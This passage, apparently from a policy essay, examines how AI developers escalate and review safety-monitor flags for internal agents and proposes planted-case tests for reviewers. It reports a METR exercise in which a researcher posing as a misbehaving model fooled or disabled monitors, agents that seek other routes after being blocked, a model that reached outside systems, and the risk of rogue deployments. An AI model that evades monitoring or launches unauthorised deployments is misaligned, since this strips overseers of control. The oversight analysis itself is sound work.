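This procedure makes clear who has authority, which many escalation rules do not. Whether it would stop an unsafe release depends on how well the advisers judge the evidence and whether the leaders listen to them. The advisory group can only recommend, and the executives who decide are also responsible for the company's commercial success. Srivastava would want someone outside the business to authorise the most serious risks. The board's committee may provide some of that independence, but it oversees the decision rather than making it.

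The written procedure may also be out of date. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit California and EU law. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the older framework remained the foundation. By August the company was rewriting its safety rules, which it admitted were outdated, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

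eWeek also reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one type while it strengthened its safeguards. This is real evidence that the company's leaders can say no. But they did so after a model had reached outside systems during a test, when the danger was obvious. It is harder to refuse a release because of a doubtful result on page 90 of an evaluation, and a developer could show that its leaders do this by publishing how often the advisers objected and what the leadership then decided.

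Anthropic's main documents are its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages severe risks, and the accompanying *Risk Reports*. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic said it expected to publish one every three to six months and to go further than the documents it releases with each new model. Pistillo and colleagues cite version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July, as evidence that people still make the major decisions. They add that Anthropic is considering whether to require human approval for "certain decisions" as its agents take on more research, but has not said which ones.

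A committee's decision also depends on the rule it applies. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" people who want to make them, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold.

Under the new wording, a committee could read the same test results, reason just as carefully and reach a different decision, so anyone who compares Anthropic's decisions over time has to check which threshold applied. There may be good reasons for the change, since experts might never agree on what counts as significant help.

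The people who make these decisions may also see the evidence only after an AI system has processed it. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI agents now summarise, filter and analyse the results of developers' safety evaluations. An executive who reads only such a summary is like a flag reviewer who never opens the log, but the executive's decision affects everyone who will use the model. The earlier tests with flawed proposals should therefore include cases where the summary leaves out the worst result.

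### What outsiders have checked

METR has done much of the published outside checking. In March, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, which assesses whether the model might undermine the company's work. METR had access to an unredacted version of the report. It reviewed the 11 February version and another it received on 3 March, and described how its two reviews differed. Like an auditor's inspection of records, such a review can find weak arguments or missing evidence, but METR did not watch anyone handle a flag.

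Another METR project came closer to a performance test. The *June 2026 Progress Report* describes how a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, acted as a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. But the researcher could plan in private, while a model's reasoning leaves a written record. METR judged that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, and that current models would find the monitors very hard to fool.

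This conclusion depends on the monitors being able to read a model's planning. It also applies only to the software, because the test didn't include the people who would have received the alerts. METR reviewed the August *Risk Report* in October, and Pistillo and colleagues cite that review as the source for Anthropic's acknowledgement that there are "simple ways to disable monitoring".

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assesses whether AI agents inside these companies might start a rogue deployment, in which agents run without the company's permission or control. As quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, METR found that internal agents "plausibly" had "the means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments. METR says the companies' redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions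 noted in the report.

Outsiders don't always get such good access. Pistillo and colleagues say that when METR later assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, most of the decisive evidence was redacted in the published version. A planned check of how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway.

The table compares the two companies for which Pistillo and colleagues give review figures.

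| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Human step for internal agents | Two safety and security teams investigate alerts | Staff review flags that remain after automated filtering |
| Volume | About 1,000 moderate alerts in five months | About 50 reviews a week, from 100,000 flags |
| Speed | Software reads a session within 30 minutes of its end | People almost always review within a week |
| Gaps in coverage | Under 0.1% of standard coding traffic, plus some other settings | Figures cover the most-used platform only |
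| Test of the people | None published, and reviewer standards are future work | Not extensively evaluated |
| Outside check | METR's pilot | METR's pilot, its reviews of risk reports and its test of the monitors |

Pistillo and colleagues don't give comparable figures for Google, Meta or xAI. They cite Google DeepMind's *AI Control Roadmap* (June 2026) as evidence that automated monitors do most of the reviewing and escalate possible problems to people. xAI was not one of the four companies in METR's pilot. A company's absence from these comparisons is not evidence that its reviewers are worse or that it has tested them less.

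### Why developers test software more than people

One likely reason is that the industry has developed its testing methods for software. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes how members check their safeguards. They test each safeguard alone to find its weaknesses, then test several together, because parts that work separately can fail in combination. They use internal safety teams, outside attackers, rewards for people who report flaws, and exercises in which one team attacks while another defends.

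The Forum recognises that safeguards can be administrative, such as policies and decision-making processes, but its report concentrates on safeguards in the model and the surrounding system. It leaves out risk governance and safety culture. For detection, it describes automated methods, such as filters and classifiers.

The Forum's argument for testing safeguards in combination applies equally to human reviewers, because a filter that passes its own test may still send them summaries they can't use.

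For *The Perils of Agency*, researchers interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM for about an hour each. Each developer drew a bowtie diagram of one risk their team had tried to reduce. The controls they used included human oversight, restricted permissions, limits on what agents could do, and checks on agents' output.

The exercise recorded the controls that developers had put in place, but nobody tested them, and the developers lacked reliable ways to do so. A bowtie diagram drawn under these conditions is a good list of things to test, but it does not prove that a system is safe.

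The interviews also suggest why such tests may not happen. Developers prioritized risks that threatened the agent's performance, user adoption or client needs. They were more reluctant to act when a safeguard would delay the product, make it less valuable or fall outside what they saw as their job. Testing reviewers has all three disadvantages, because it takes staff time, adds no feature that customers will notice, and may be no one's job on the product team.

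Some developers set strict standards for their agents. One participant considered an IT agent actively harmful if its performance fell below 80%. A team that can set such a minimum could also set one for the person who checks the agent.

The study covers one company, and the three researchers who coded the interviews worked there at the time, although they developed the themes with outside colleagues. All the participants had already worked on reducing the risks of agents, so developers without that experience probably know even less about whether their controls work.

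### The case for reviewing so few cases

Developers can reasonably argue that low review rates are sensible triage. About 30,000 agents were working at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026, according to Pistillo and colleagues, and nobody could read everything they did. Reviewing 50 million transcripts a week at six minutes each would take 125,000 full-time reviewers. Almost all of them would read only harmless logs, and people doing that kind of work become less likely to notice danger.

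Human review also raises privacy concerns. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI argues that showing people only the sessions that look problematic helps limit wider review. Developers also have protections besides human review. Some monitors block a dangerous action immediately, although Pistillo and colleagues note that an agent can then look for another way to do the same thing.

These arguments are convincing against reading everything, but weaker as a defence of reading only 50 cases a week, since Anthropic could choose a number in between. At six minutes per flag, about 250 full-time reviewers could read all 100,000, and 13 could read 5,000. Whether Anthropic should have people read more depends on what the unread flags contain.

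Suppose 20 of a week's 100,000 flags mark real dangers, and reviewers catch 80% of the dangerous cases they see. The table shows how the result depends on the way the company chooses its 50 cases.

| How the company chooses the 50 | Dangerous cases that reach a person each week | Dangerous cases caught each week |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| A filter that keeps half of the dangerous cases | 10 | 8 |
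| A filter that keeps 90% of them | 18 | 14.4 |

The company reviews one flag in 2,000 in every row, but dangerous cases reach a person about once every two years in the first row and 18 times a week in the last. An outsider therefore can't judge whether the triage is good from the share reviewed. Pistillo and colleagues' estimate is better evidence of how much the companies rely on software than of how much danger they miss.

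Developers could check the filter by having people read a random sample of the flags it discards. This would reveal a badly faulty filter, but it is a weak test for rare dangers. If people read 299 discarded flags and found none dangerous, they could rule out a rate above 1%, but the filter could still be discarding about 1,000 dangerous flags a week. To show that it discards fewer than ten dangerous flags a week, they would have to read about 30,000 discarded flags without finding a dangerous one.

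Planted cases would give an answer sooner. If the company added 59 dangerous transcripts before the filter, and the filter and reviewers together caught every one, the company could claim that they miss less than 5% of transcripts with the kinds of danger tested. Planting all 59 in one week would more than double the reviewers' work and probably alert them to the test. Planting five a week would take 12 weeks and add at most 10% to their caseload. The company would also need harmless cases, as in any seeded test.

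A developer would then have to compare its response times with the time to harm for each kind of danger. A review within a week might be early enough for a back door in a model that is months from release, but much too late for a stolen password. A developer that published the share of planted dangers it caught, and the share it caught in time, could defend reading one transcript in a million. Without those results, triage is a reasonable way to organise the work, but outsiders cannot tell how many dangerous cases it misses.
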